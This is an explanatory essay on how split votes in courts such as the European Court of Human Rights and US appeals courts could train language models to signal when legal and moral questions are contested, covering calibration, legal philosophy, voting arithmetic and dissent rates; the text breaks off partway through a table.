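# Learning from split court decisions to represent reasonable legal and moral disagreement

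## What is a split decision, and what could a language model learn from one?

A split decision is a ruling by a group of judges, called a panel, in which at least one judge voted against the result. Many appeal, constitutional and international courts publish these rulings with the vote count and the dissenting judges' reasons. They are unusual records because they show several trained people who read the same file, heard the same arguments, had to vote, and reached different answers.

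Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now answer legal and moral questions for a very large number of people. They can be falsely confident, presenting an answer as settled when the question is contested, meaning that competent judges with the same materials reach different answers. An accuracy score does not measure this fault, since the answer may well be the one the court gave. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether models could learn to recognise contested questions from the votes of divided courts.

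### How a panel decides

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has broken the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950). Under that treaty, the court sits as a single judge, a committee of three, a Chamber of seven or a Grand Chamber of seventeen. Only a Chamber or Grand Chamber can split over whether a state broke the Convention, because a committee can give judgment only if it is unanimous and the court's case law on the point is already well established. If either condition is not met, the case goes to a Chamber.

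Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), a Chamber of seven judges always includes the judge elected for the state under complaint and the president of the Section, one of the standing groups into which the court divides its members. The president picks the others in rotation from the same Section, so a Chamber is not a random draw from the court's judges. The judges deliberate in secret and then vote, normally by show of hands. Nobody may abstain in the final vote on the merits, and the majority decides.

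The judgment gives the size of the majority, and any judge who took part may attach a separate opinion. A dissent is a vote against the result, or the opinion that explains such a vote. A concurrence is an opinion by a judge who voted with the majority but has different or further reasons. Judges may also record a bare dissent, which gives no reasons. A final judgment has the same effect on the parties whether the vote was four to three or unanimous, and a state must obey it in either case.

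A party has three months after a Chamber's judgment to ask for the Grand Chamber to rehear the case. Five judges screen the request and accept it if the case raises a serious question of interpretation or a serious issue of general importance. Only two of the original seven judges, the Chamber's president and the judge for the state concerned, may sit again. A Chamber can also send a case to the Grand Chamber before ruling on it, and must do so if its ruling might contradict the court's earlier case law. Some of the hardest questions therefore never receive a seven-judge vote.

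Federal appeals in the United States go to thirteen courts of appeals, known as circuits, where three judges usually hear a case. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, a majority of a circuit's active judges can order a hearing "in banc" (more often spelled en banc), before all of them or a smaller number where the law allows it. One circuit's decisions don't bind another, so each may decide a question of federal law until the Supreme Court or Congress settles it. When two circuits answer the same question differently, the conflict is called a circuit split. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) lists 97 such conflicts that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still open in July 2026.

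One current conflict concerns immigrants whom the government holds without bond. A statute requires detention for certain people "seeking admission" to the United States, and courts disagree over whether that phrase covers someone who entered unlawfully and already lives in the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026), the Fifth and Eighth Circuits had read it to cover such people, while the Second, Sixth, Tenth and Eleventh had not. In July 2026 the Seventh and Ninth joined the larger group on the same day, each by a divided panel. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear the dispute, which affects tens of thousands of people, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026).

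### Three signals of disagreement

Votes within one panel are the clearest evidence of disagreement between judges, because the judges all consider the same facts, arguments and wording of the question. But each panel casts only a few votes, and its judges talk to each other before voting.

Conflicting rulings by different courts involve more judges, and the courts deliberate separately. They can also reveal a disagreement that no dissent records, as when two three-judge panels rule unanimously in opposite directions and six judges have therefore divided evenly. But the facts differ from case to case. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the US Supreme Court, distinguishes "clean" splits, in which courts apply the same precedents to exactly the same question and disagree, from "messy" ones, in which they take different approaches to it or rule on facts that are easy to tell apart. Only a clean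 split is good evidence of a contested question. Researchers also cannot count every ruling as an independent opinion, since the first published decision in a circuit generally binds that circuit's later panels.

The remaining signal is inter-judge variance, the differences in outcome that come from which judge decides rather than from the case. It appears only across many cases. Suppose two judges are randomly assigned asylum claims from the same queue, and after several hundred claims one has granted 60% and the other 30%. Random assignment makes their caseloads alike on average, so the gap must come largely from the judges. If both decided the same claims, they would disagree about at least 30 in every 100, and possibly about 90 if they favour different kinds of claimant. But only one judge decided each claim, so we can tell that the two disagree often but not which claims they disagree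 about.

### What a label keeps of a 5–2 vote

In an invented case, a newspaper prints a page from a minister's medical file, which proves that the minister hid a serious illness during an election campaign. A national court fines the paper for breach of privacy, and the paper complains to a human rights court of seven judges. Five judges find that the fine violated the paper's freedom of expression, because voters had a right to know about the illness. Two dissent, writing that the paper could have reported the illness without printing the page.

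To train a model on this case, a researcher pairs a text of the facts with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. The model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in the text and produces a score for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the numbers slightly to give the labelled answer a higher probability next time, and repeats this over thousands of cases. A chatbot is first trained in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label. A researcher can therefore look up the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word after a legal question, or ask it for a percentage, though the two numbers may differ.

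The usual choice is a majority label, which records only the winning outcome, here "violation found". Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, point out that earlier work on classifying Strasbourg judgments mostly evaluated models against majority labels. The newspaper case and a 4–3 case both get the same label as a 7–0 judgment, while a 3–4 case gets the opposite label, although it differs from the 4–3 case by only one judge's vote. Training on these labels pushes the model towards certainty in all four cases.

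A soft label, which is a probability distribution taken from the judges' votes, would record the 5/7 vote for a violation as about 0.71, with 0.29 against. It would still leave out the judges' reasons. The two dissenters objected only to the manner in which a minister's illness was made public, not to the public's learning of it.

### Three questions about one case

People tend to treat one percentage as the answer to three questions: what the court will rule, how far judges divide, and how sure the model is of its own answer. In the newspaper case, the three answers differ.

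The ruling is a single event, and once the judgment is out the answer is simply "violation". The division among judges is 5/7 within the panel. Among the pool of judges, meaning everyone who could have been assigned the case, nobody knows it. Suppose, though, that exactly 5/7 of a large pool would vote for a violation, and that a court draws seven of them at random who vote independently. The chance that at least four find a violation is

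Σ C(7,k) · (5/7)^k · (2/7)^(7−k), summed from k = 4 to 7, which is about 0.89.

With seventeen judges drawn from the same pool, the chance of a majority for a violation rises to 0.97, even though the judges are as divided as before. These figures are only an illustration, because real judges deliberate and real Chambers are not random draws. But a model that gives 97% here is making an excellent forecast of the ruling, and a reader who takes that number for the degree of agreement among judges will be badly misinformed.

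Confidence calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated in this sense, about nine in ten of the cases in which it gives 90% should turn out as it predicted. Human calibration is the match between the model's probabilities and the distribution of human answers. According to Xu and colleagues, confidence calibration requires a model to be unsure when it does not know the answer, while human calibration requires it to be unsure when people are unsure.

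The probability that a side wins can differ from the share of judges who vote for it. Suppose every case in a court ends 5–2 for the side the model picked. A model that always gives that side 100% is perfectly calibrated as a forecaster but misstates the judges' division every time. If it always gives 71% instead, it describes the division correctly, but the number is far too low as a forecast of the ruling. A model that is to answer both questions therefore has to report the two separately. It can also give a high probability that the judges will divide. For example, "Probably a violation, and almost certainly not a unanimous one" expresses confidence in the split without overstating confidence in the ruling.

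### Ignorance and disagreement

Suppose a model gives 0.7 for a violation in the newspaper case. It may have learned that this sort of complaint splits a bench about five to two. Or it may not have seen a recent precedent that makes the case an easy 7–0 in one direction, in which case 0.7 is its estimate of the chance that the unanimous ruling finds a violation. Showing the model the precedent would remove the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain.

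*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) shows that the total uncertainty in a predicted distribution of answers is the sum of two parts. One is the disagreement expected among the people answering, and the other is the model's ignorance, measured by how much one more answer would teach about that disagreement. Lail, who works at the company Composo AI, tested this on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. An OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, read a more or less informative description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and Lail then revealed up to ten real rolls. As the rolls gave evidence of each die's odds, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052. Seeing more rolls doesn't make a die less random, and the estimate of the dice's own randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near the true value of 0.892.

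For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, the same model then predicted how 100 people had divided over whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its prediction error was about three times the unavoidable sampling error, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. The test used everyday sentences and a single way of prompting, so the result does not transfer directly to law. It does suggest that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how accurately it describes people's judgments.

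Xu and colleagues class split court votes as aleatoric because they consider the disagreement among judges inherent. That is a sensible working assumption for someone building a model, who cannot make the judges agree by collecting more judgments. But it may not hold for every split. Their own list of sources of disagreement includes long and confusingly drafted case files, as well as clashes of values and openly worded law, and a clearer file might have led some dissenters to agree with the majority. It is a question for legal philosophy whether a split that remained after every such improvement would amount to indeterminacy, meaning that the law supplies no single correct answer.

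### From noise to information

Researchers in language processing took a long time to see value in disagreement between annotators, the people who label data. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces the change. Early systems handled narrow tasks, such as picking out names in a text. Researchers assumed that each item had one correct label, which an expert could supply, and that if two annotators disagreed, one of them had made a mistake. From the 1990s onward, the tasks moved towards everyday language, and large numbers of online workers took over much of the labelling. These workers kept disagreeing on questions such as whether a post is hateful. Later studies found systematic disagreement even about whether one sentence follows from another, a task that had been considered objective.

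In 2022 Barbara Plank, one of the paper's authors, named the phenomenon "human label variation" to distinguish legitimate differences from mistakes such as misreading an instruction. The distinction matters for chatbots because developers train them on people's preferences between possible replies. Citing work by Zhang and others, Xu and colleagues report that more than 30% of the examples in two collections of such preferences contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those. Yet most major public collections keep one label per example. The paper argues that preserving the variation should be a goal in itself and offers courts as a model, since they issue one binding ruling and record the dissents alongside it.

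Judges give reasons and have far more time than an online worker, but so few of them decide each case that their votes are a less precise guide to how a wider population would divide. When 71 of 100 randomly chosen annotators give the same answer, a standard 95% interval puts the share in the wider population between about 61% and 80%. When five of seven randomly chosen judges do, which is nearly the same proportion, the interval runs from 29% to 96%.

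## Does disagreement among judges show that a question has no right answer?

Suppose a researcher put the newspaper case to every judge in the pool and found that they, too, divided five to two. The question would be contested, but it might still have a right answer, which five-sevenths of the judges had found and the rest had missed. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how often hard cases have right answers, and what a model should conclude from a split depends partly on who is right.

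### Why judges divide

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how law can leave a case unsettled in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that no drafting could remove every such doubt. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't fully decided what they want until an unforeseen case arises. The people who wrote the park rule preferred quiet to cars, but never considered whether they preferred it to children in toy cars. Rules of interpretation can't remove every doubt either, because they also consist of general words.

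Hart called this feature of rules open texture. When a case falls at the edge of a rule, judges must decide whether it is enough like the plain cases in the ways that matter, and Hart saw that decision as a choice. A judge can have good reasons for one answer, and a colleague with other good reasons may choose differently without making a mistake. The room for choice varies by field. A rule against killing has few exceptions, whereas a duty to charge a "fair rate" settles only the extreme cases in advance.

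For Hart, plain cases are the familiar ones, where people generally agree that the rule's words apply. So if a model's only information about a case is that the panel split 5–4, the split is good evidence that the case lay near the edge of a rule and that the judges had to choose. The evidence isn't conclusive, because judges sometimes misread a plain rule.

In *No Right Answer?* (1978), Ronald Dworkin defends what he calls the unpopular view that such cases may well have right answers. He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is divided over whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious. Lawyers still talk as if the contract must be either valid, so the judge has a duty to enforce it, or not valid, so the judge has a duty to refuse. Dworkin sees nothing wrong with this. People also disagree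 about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but nobody concludes that the question has no right answer.

An opponent might say that there is a third category between valid and invalid contracts, just as there is middle age between youth and old age. Dworkin accepts that a legal system could have one, perhaps by calling some contracts "inchoate" and letting judges enforce them or not as they thought best. But lawyers use "valid" in a way that leaves no room for a third category. The opponent might instead say that some contracts sit on the border between valid and invalid, where neither description is true. Dworkin replies that a vague word in a statute need not leave the law vague if judges can use legal principles to decide how to read it. He argues that a mature legal system contains so much material for judges to draw on that cases without a right answer are rare enough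 to be exotic.

If Dworkin is right, a 5–4 vote shows that at least four judges were wrong, but not which ones. A model should then represent the answer as uncertain rather than nonexistent. But the comparison with Richard III is weaker than it looks, because historians broadly agree on what kind of evidence would settle whether he was a murderer, while lawyers who disagree about Tom's contract may also disagree about what would settle it.

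The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s thought the law settles far less than Hart believed. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, observed in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that lawyers have two accepted ways of reading a precedent. They can confine an unwelcome one to its facts and read a welcome one as a broad principle. If both sides can do this with most precedents, the precedents alone will seldom decide a case. The critical legal studies movement of the 1970s and 1980s went further. Its scholars saw law as a political practice whose outcomes reflect existing power, according to *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025).

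On this view, a 5–4 vote has no special significance. The law might have done just as little to dictate the result of a 9–0 case, because the nine judges might agree only because they share an outlook. A model would mainly learn from the vote who was on the bench. The problem with stronger versions of this claim is that appeal courts see an unusual sample of legal questions. When the law is clear, lawyers tend to advise their clients to settle or not to sue, so a disproportionate share of the cases that reach a panel are doubtful.

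Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge for more than three decades, took a more moderate position. EPPC's *How Judge Posner Thinks Judges Should Think*, a critical review of his book on judging, quotes him as asking only that a decision be reasonable in light of the interests at stake, not necessarily "right".

Part of the dispute is over what counts as law. Diamond, in *Lawfinding's Dilemma* (2025), describes two things that "finding the law" can mean. If it means learning facts that anyone could check, such as what a legislature enacted, the law often runs out, leaving judges to decide on some other basis. If it means working out what makes the whole body of law coherent, the law may almost never run out, but finding it takes moral and political judgment. Hart and Dworkin could thus agree about everything that happened when nine judges divided over a contract and still disagree about whether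 the law had run out. A model can report that the judges divided, and why, without taking a side in that dispute.

John Rawls explained disagreement in a way that leaves open whether a question has a right answer. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he lists the "burdens of judgment", the reasons why people who think well and in good faith still disagree. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on what matters but not on how much, and their life experience affects the weights they choose. Concepts are vague, there are often strong considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value. Rawls distinguishes these causes from prejudice, self-interest and wilful blindness. He also denies that his argument is sceptical, since people may reasonably disagree about something that is true.

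Rawls was writing about citizens with different religions and philosophies. Judges share a training and have to apply the same statutes, so some of the burdens of judgment probably affect them less. A model could not determine from a 5–4 vote alone whether the burdens or one of the vices explained the split.

### A colleague's vote as evidence

If two equally careful people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, each has a reason to doubt their own. In *The Votes of Other Judges*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2016) ask whether judges who disagree have the same reason for doubt. They contrast a judge who considers only the legal sources and the arguments with one who also considers the information in colleagues' votes.

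The issue is sharpest when a legal rule depends on whether something is clear. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, US federal courts that found a statute ambiguous had to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of it. Five justices could find that a statute clearly meant one thing while four found that it clearly meant the opposite. If judges may learn from one another's votes, such a split is evidence that the statute is ambiguous. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024). As Diamond shows, the ruling rests on the assumption that even a statute that looks impenetrable has a single best meaning.

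Other doctrines still depend on whether the law was clear. In the United States, police officers who violate the Constitution generally owe damages only if the law was clearly established at the time. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that officers had acted unlawfully when they brought journalists into a home, but excused them from paying damages, partly because judges had disagreed on the point. The Court treated this disagreement as evidence that the law had been unclear, but still gave what it considered the right answer.

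Baude and Doerfler's *Arguing with Friends* (2018) objects to giving weight to every colleague's vote regardless of that colleague's method. Some judges are textualists, who look for the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, while others give more weight to its purpose or consequences. The paper argues that a textualist should hesitate when another textualist disagrees, because the same method has produced a different result, but that disagreement from a judge with a very different method is "old news". Justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, for example, spent years on the Supreme Court defending opposed approaches. Baude and Doerfler point out that such colleagues have already had ample opportunity to take their basic disputes into account (quoted in Krauss 2018, *Disagreement and Adjudication*).

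Suppose a textualist judge is 70% confident in an answer, which is odds of 7 to 3. An equally reliable textualist colleague, who reached a view separately, disagrees. That vote is 3/7 as likely if the first judge is right as if the first judge is wrong, so the odds fall to 1 to 1 and the confidence to 50%. Now suppose the dissenter's method instead leads to the opposite vote in nine out of ten such cases, whichever answer is correct. The dissent is then equally likely whether the first judge is right or wrong, so the first judge should stay at 70%. By the same logic, a judge's vote against the usual result of their own method is unusually strong evidence, since something in the case probably caused it.

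Houghton (2025), in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, thinks this is too lenient on judges. He counts people as peers if they are about equally rational, have access to the same evidence, and share a method. He defines the shared method broadly, as inferring the law from its sources, so textualists and their opponents can be peers, just as two physicists can be peers while favouring different theories. A textualist who dismisses a colleague's vote because textualism is correct is assuming what is in dispute.

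That is a fair complaint about the textualist's argument, but it doesn't make a fully predictable dissent informative. A judge should take a dispute about method into account once, on learning that able colleagues reject the method, and not again each time they vote as expected. A judge who never did so is overconfident, and Houghton is right to ask for more humility.

A model that must say whether a question is contested has a different task from either judge, and for that task a predictable dissent counts as much as a surprising one. If textualists and their opponents always divide over a question, it is contested, even if the latest vote surprises no one.

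### How much a majority proves

The same arithmetic extends to a whole panel. Assume that a question has exactly two possible answers, one of them right, and that before the vote each is equally likely to be the right one. Each judge independently picks the right answer with probability p. If *a* judges vote for the first answer and *b* for the second, the odds that the first is right are

[p^a · (1−p)^b] / [(1−p)^a · p^b] = (p / (1−p))^(a−b).

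With p = 0.7, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3 and each vote against multiplies them by 3/7. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so only the margin *a* − *b* matters.

| Vote | Majority's vote share | Margin | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 67% | 1 | 70% |
| 5–4 | 56% | 1 | 70% |
| 3–0 | 100% | 3 | 93% |
| 5–2 | 71% | 3 | 93% |
| 6–3 | 67% | 3 | 93% |
| 9–0 | 100% | 9 | 99.95% |

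A 2–1 and a 6–3 ruling have the same vote share, but the 6–3 majority is much more likely to be right. A unanimous ruling by three judges is no better evidence than the 6–3 ruling. A soft label taken from the vote share is therefore a poor estimate of whether the majority got the law right, even under these ideal conditions.

In the ideal model, a 5–4 ruling is exactly as good evidence as the opinion of one judge sitting alone. Nine independent judges of this quality would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, but that figure averages over close and lopsided votes, so it no longer applies once we know the vote was 5–4. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) note that higher courts almost always have larger panels, and trace this to a widely shared "naive belief" that more judges make better decisions. The model supports that belief on average, but not for the closest cases. It is also not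 obvious why a bare majority should bind everyone else. Jeremy Waldron's *Five to Four* (2014) finds that arguments from political equality, which help to justify majority rule among citizens, are hard to apply to unelected judges.

Evidence from outside the panel can also outweigh a narrow vote. If the statute and earlier rulings made the minority's answer 80% likely before the vote, a 5–4 vote against it would leave the majority only 37% likely to be right.

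### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that we know how reliable the judges are, but they are surely less reliable in some cases than in others. Suppose that each judge has a 70% chance of being right in half of all cases and only a 50% chance in the other, harder half. The harder cases produce 5–4 votes about twice as often as the easier ones. A 5–4 vote therefore suggests that the case is hard, and the chance that the majority is right is about 57% rather than 70%. With a 9–8 vote it is 54%. The size of the panel now matters as well as the margin, because a near-even split among many judges is stronger evidence that none of them can tell which answer is right.

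This gives some support to Houghton's advice that judges who are divided about five to four, after hearing each other's arguments, should suspend belief about what the law is. He thinks the question may still have a right answer, even if the evidence is too poor to establish it. His advice is less clear for votes that fall between an even split and unanimity. He applies it to *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about whether a murderer could inherit from his victim, but he presumes that the judges were evenly divided, when the vote was 5–2.

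Correlated votes cause a different problem. Suppose a court rules 6–3, but five of the six judges in the majority follow the sixth, while the three dissenters each worked the case out alone. The majority's six votes then count as only one independent vote against three, and the majority has only a 16% chance of being right. A model given only the vote count would estimate that chance at 93%.

Shared mistakes reduce the reliability of unanimous rulings the most. Suppose that in one case in a hundred, something misleads all nine judges into voting for the wrong answer, such as a precedent that both parties misdescribe. In the other 99, they vote independently as before. Independent judges who are right 70% of the time would all choose the right answer in only about 4% of cases, so the shared mistakes account for a fifth of all unanimous rulings. The reliability of a 9–0 vote falls from 99.95%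 to 80%, while a 5–4 vote is as reliable as before. Real courts are unanimous far more often than 4% of the time. That may be because many of their cases are easy or because judges influence one another, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

The most serious problem arises if the question has no right answer. Suppose a thousand judges consider the newspaper case separately and 700 find a violation. If there is a right answer and each judge has a 70% chance of finding it, the majority is almost certainly right. But if there is no right answer, and 70% of judges happen to care more about a free press than about a minister's privacy, the vote will be the same. The formula would still give a probability very close to 100% that the majority is right, even though there would be nothing for it to be right about. More votes on the case wouldn't show which explanation is correct, because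 both predict the same 70/30 split however many judges take part.

So how much judges agree cannot by itself show whether a question has a right answer. In both versions of the example, though, the thousand votes accurately measure how the pool divides. A researcher can train a model to predict that division without first settling the argument between Hart and Dworkin.

### Telling reasonable disagreement from mistakes

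We also can't tell a reasonable dissent from a careless or biased one by counting votes. We have to look at the judges' reasons and at how they behave in other cases.

Judges may disagree because they worked from different facts or different law, so that is the first thing to check. A dissent that relies on an overruled precedent is an error if the dissenter would abandon it on learning of the overruling. Houghton treats disagreement as a stalemate between peers only after they have shared all their evidence and tried to persuade one another. Published opinions often show whether this happened, because in good majority and dissenting opinions the judges answer each other's main arguments. A dissent without stated reasons gives a reader nothing to check, and a judge's disagreement goes unrecorded if the judge votes with the majority.

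It should be possible to find where the two sides start to disagree. If they accept the same facts and precedents but weigh privacy and press freedom differently, or disagree about what a vague word covers, Rawls's burdens of judgment explain the split, and neither side has necessarily reasoned badly. If one side has to deny something that the evidence plainly establishes, those burdens don't explain the split.

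Bias is harder to detect in a single case. One can ask whether the dissenters would have voted the same way if the minister had belonged to another party, but one can probably answer only by looking at their record in similar cases. Even a regular pattern may have an explanation other than bias. Baude and Doerfler tentatively suggest that judges' greater readiness to learn from colleagues who share their method may explain, and partly justify, the ideological clusters on the US Supreme Court. A judge who reasons honestly can consistently vote according to a method, but not according to who the parties are. Carelessness also shows up mainly across cases, when a judge treats nearly identical files differently and cannot explain why.

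A split is also stronger evidence of reasonable disagreement if other competent judges divide the same way when they consider the question separately. A lone dissenter in an 8–1 case may have an eccentric view or may have misread the file. If judges on another court independently reach the same view for similar reasons, an individual error is a less likely explanation, though they may all have inherited the same mistake.

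The tone of an opinion is a bad guide to how certain the judge was. In *Super-Dicta*, Cox (2025) imagines a judge who thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that a defendant's copying was lawful. The judge might rationally flip a coin to decide, but could not rationally write an opinion that gave the coin as the reason. The published opinion would defend one side as if the law required it. Cox argues that the same holds for less extreme doubts, so conscientious judges will write confident opinions even when they are uncertain. Nine hesitant judges and nine certain ones can therefore produce the same 5–4 vote and equally forceful opinions, and a model trained on those opinions could easily learn the certainty they express but miss any doubt the judges had.

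The split in the newspaper case looks reasonable by these standards, since the two dissenters objected only to printing the page itself, which is largely a question of how much weight to give a patient's privacy. If they had voted against the paper because they believed the page was forged, even though the government had admitted it was genuine, their dissent would have been a plain mistake, but the soft label would still be 0.71.

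## How often do judges dissent, and what do their votes conceal?

A vote share can measure disagreement only if judges who disagree vote against the majority and the court publishes the count. Courts differ widely in how often they publish dissents. At least one justice dissents in more than half of the cases the US Supreme Court hears. The federal appeals courts one level below publish a dissent in fewer than one case in ten, and some courts never publish one.

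### Rates and counting rules

In the Supreme Court's 2025–26 term, the justices were unanimous in 25 cases, just under 44% of those argued, according to the Californian broadcaster KION. At least one justice dissented in the other cases, about 56%, which is close to the average for the past 20 years. In the previous term, 42% of decisions were unanimous, according to SCOTUSblog.

People use "dissent rate" for both the share of cases with at least one dissent and the share of individual votes that are dissents, which is much smaller. Epstein, Martin and Nelson found that the average justice voted with the majority 83% of the time in 2024–25, so about 17% of votes were dissents, even though 58% of cases had at least one.

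Neither number covers emergency applications, in which a party asks the Court to block or revive a policy while a lawsuit continues. In *158. The Court's Unanimity is Greatly Exaggerated*, Vladeck counts 122 rulings by the full Court on such applications in the 2023–24 term. Justices need not disclose how they voted on these, so an order without a noted dissent was not necessarily unanimous.

*Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, 2026) used a language model to code the roughly 440,000 opinions that the federal courts of appeals published between 1892 and 2025. Its totals imply a dissent in about 7.9% of cases with three judges. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) found nearly the same rate, 7.8%, in a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from around 1990. But when it divided the dissents from 1990 to 2007 by all the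 cases decided on the merits, published or not, the rate fell to 2.6%. Judges rarely bother to record a dissent from an unpublished decision, which in most courts nobody can cite as precedent. A dissent may also be a reason to publish. Published opinions therefore overstate how often appeals judges openly disagree.

The records of dissents need checking. The courts' administrative database marks about 14,000 published cases since 1971 as having a dissent, but Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found about 13,000 more dissents with a judge's name on them. They also found about 8,000 separate opinions, some of them dissents, that digitisation had merged into the majority's text. A model trained on the uncorrected files would learn to attribute some dissenting arguments to the majority.

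At the European Court of Human Rights, most Chamber judgments are unanimous, but the Grand Chamber usually divides. The judges vote separately on each complaint, so one judgment can be unanimous about privacy and 4–3 about free expression. The court's dissent rate therefore depends on whether judgments or complaints are counted, and it falls if the count includes committees, whose judgments are always unanimous. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has allowed judges to publish dissents since 1970, but fewer than one in ten of the decisions in its official reports include one. The German court sometimes announces a vote count without saying how each judge voted.

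The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on EU law, issues a single judgment with no vote count or dissents. France's highest courts do the same. The usual justification is that secrecy protects judges from pressure, which matters at the EU court because governments decide every six years whether to reappoint its judges. A researcher who labelled these judgments as unanimous would be inventing data, because the vote share is unknown.

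### Why the Supreme Court divides more often

The Supreme Court chooses its cases and hears fewer than 100 a year. It often takes a case because lower courts have disagreed about the question. Empirical SCOTUS (2025) cautions that argued cases don't represent the Court's wider work, which is mostly deciding which appeals to refuse. Appeals courts also have to decide routine appeals. Their judges are busier too, writing an average of 54 majority opinions a year, compared with eight to ten for a justice, according to Epstein and colleagues.

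Panel size matters as well, because nine people are less likely to agree than three. Suppose each of *n* judges independently favours the appellant with probability *p*, and that when there is disagreement it leads to a published dissent with probability *d*. In the model that Epstein and colleagues use, the chance of at least one dissent is

d × [1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ].

If each judge has a 90% chance of favoring the same side (*p* = 0.9) and always dissents when they disagree, a panel of three has a dissent in 27% of cases and a panel of nine in 61%. Panel size alone therefore roughly doubles the rate. The actual gap is far larger, since the Supreme Court's rate is about 60% and the rate in published appeals decisions is about 8%. Epstein and colleagues conclude that appeals judges are much less willing to dissent. If *p* is still 0.9, the model gives a rate of 8% for a panel of three when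 *d*, the chance that a disagreement leads to a dissent, is about 0.3. About seven in ten disagreements would then never become public.

That conclusion assumes that the two courts' cases are equally hard, and they aren't. If *p* were 0.97 in the appeals courts, judges who dissented every time they disagreed would produce a dissent rate of just under 9%. A low rate could therefore result from either silent disagreement or easy cases. Comparing only published decisions makes the two courts' cases more similar, but probably not similar enough to support the conclusion.

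### The price of a dissent

Better evidence comes from studying how dissenting burdens a judge and what it achieves. Epstein and colleagues call judges' reluctance to dissent "dissent aversion". In their account, a judge must write a majority opinion when assigned one but can choose whether to write a dissent. Writing a dissent takes time and creates work for the majority, which may have to respond to it. Colleagues may then be less accommodating in later cases.

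In one sample of appeals, the majority opinion averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there wasn't. A gap of about 1,380 words remained after controlling for the circuit, its caseload, the type of case and whether the court reversed the lower court. Yet dissents are rarely cited. In Supreme Court cases with one dissenting opinion, later Supreme Court opinions cited the majority 7.8 times on average and the dissent 0.24 times. A dissent in an appeals court does make Supreme Court review more likely, but the chance remains tiny.

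If judges weigh these drawbacks, dissents should be rarer where judges are busier and in small circuits, where the same judges often sit together. Epstein and colleagues found both patterns, and also found more dissents in circuits whose judges were further apart ideologically. The caseload result may instead reflect busy circuits hearing more routine appeals, but it's harder to see why small circuits would have easier cases.

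The paper uses a hypothetical circuit to show how much disagreement votes could conceal. The circuit has five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic ones. Appointees of different parties disagree in 40% of cases, and a judge who sits with two appointees of the other party dissents from a quarter of the results he or she disagrees with. The circuit would then publish about eight dissents per 100 cases, compared with about 32 if judges dissented whenever they disagreed. The inputs are invented, but eight per 100 is very close to the real rate for published opinions.

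A judge who disagrees can also influence the ruling without dissenting. The majority may narrow its ruling or soften its language to keep the third judge's vote. Or a judge who feels strongly may threaten to dissent, and a colleague who leans mildly the other way may give in, leaving the remaining judge little reason to hold out. All of these cases can end in 3–0 rulings, even though in the last one, two of the three judges originally opposed the result.

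Even Supreme Court justices change their votes between their private conference and the published decision. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, cited by Epstein and colleagues, found that at least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms, generally to join the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases in which he had first voted with the minority, and moved the other way in only 3.3%. Some justices surely switched because they were persuaded, but whatever the reasons, the switches on balance make the published votes closer to unanimous than the conference votes.

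### The same judge in different company

Appeals courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so researchers can compare how a judge votes when sitting with different colleagues. In a 1997 study of environmental cases at the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Richard Revesz found that the party of the presidents who appointed a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the party of the president who appointed the judge.

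In their 2006 book *Are Judges Political?*, Cass Sunstein and co-authors extended the approach to thousands of published decisions on politically disputed subjects. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes roughly 12 percentage points more often than Republican appointees, and both groups voted more ideologically when they sat only with appointees of their own party. On abortion and the death penalty, judges' votes also split by party, but their colleagues had no detectable effect on how they voted. This pattern would be expected if judges go along with colleagues mainly on issues they don't care much about.

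Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec repeated the test on 1.2 million votes. They call a vote aligned if it is liberal and the judge is a Democratic appointee, or conservative and the judge is a Republican appointee. Comparing each judge's votes across different panels within the same circuit and year, they found the following averages:

| Judge's position | Aligned votes |
|---|---|
| All three judges appointed by the same party | 56.6% |
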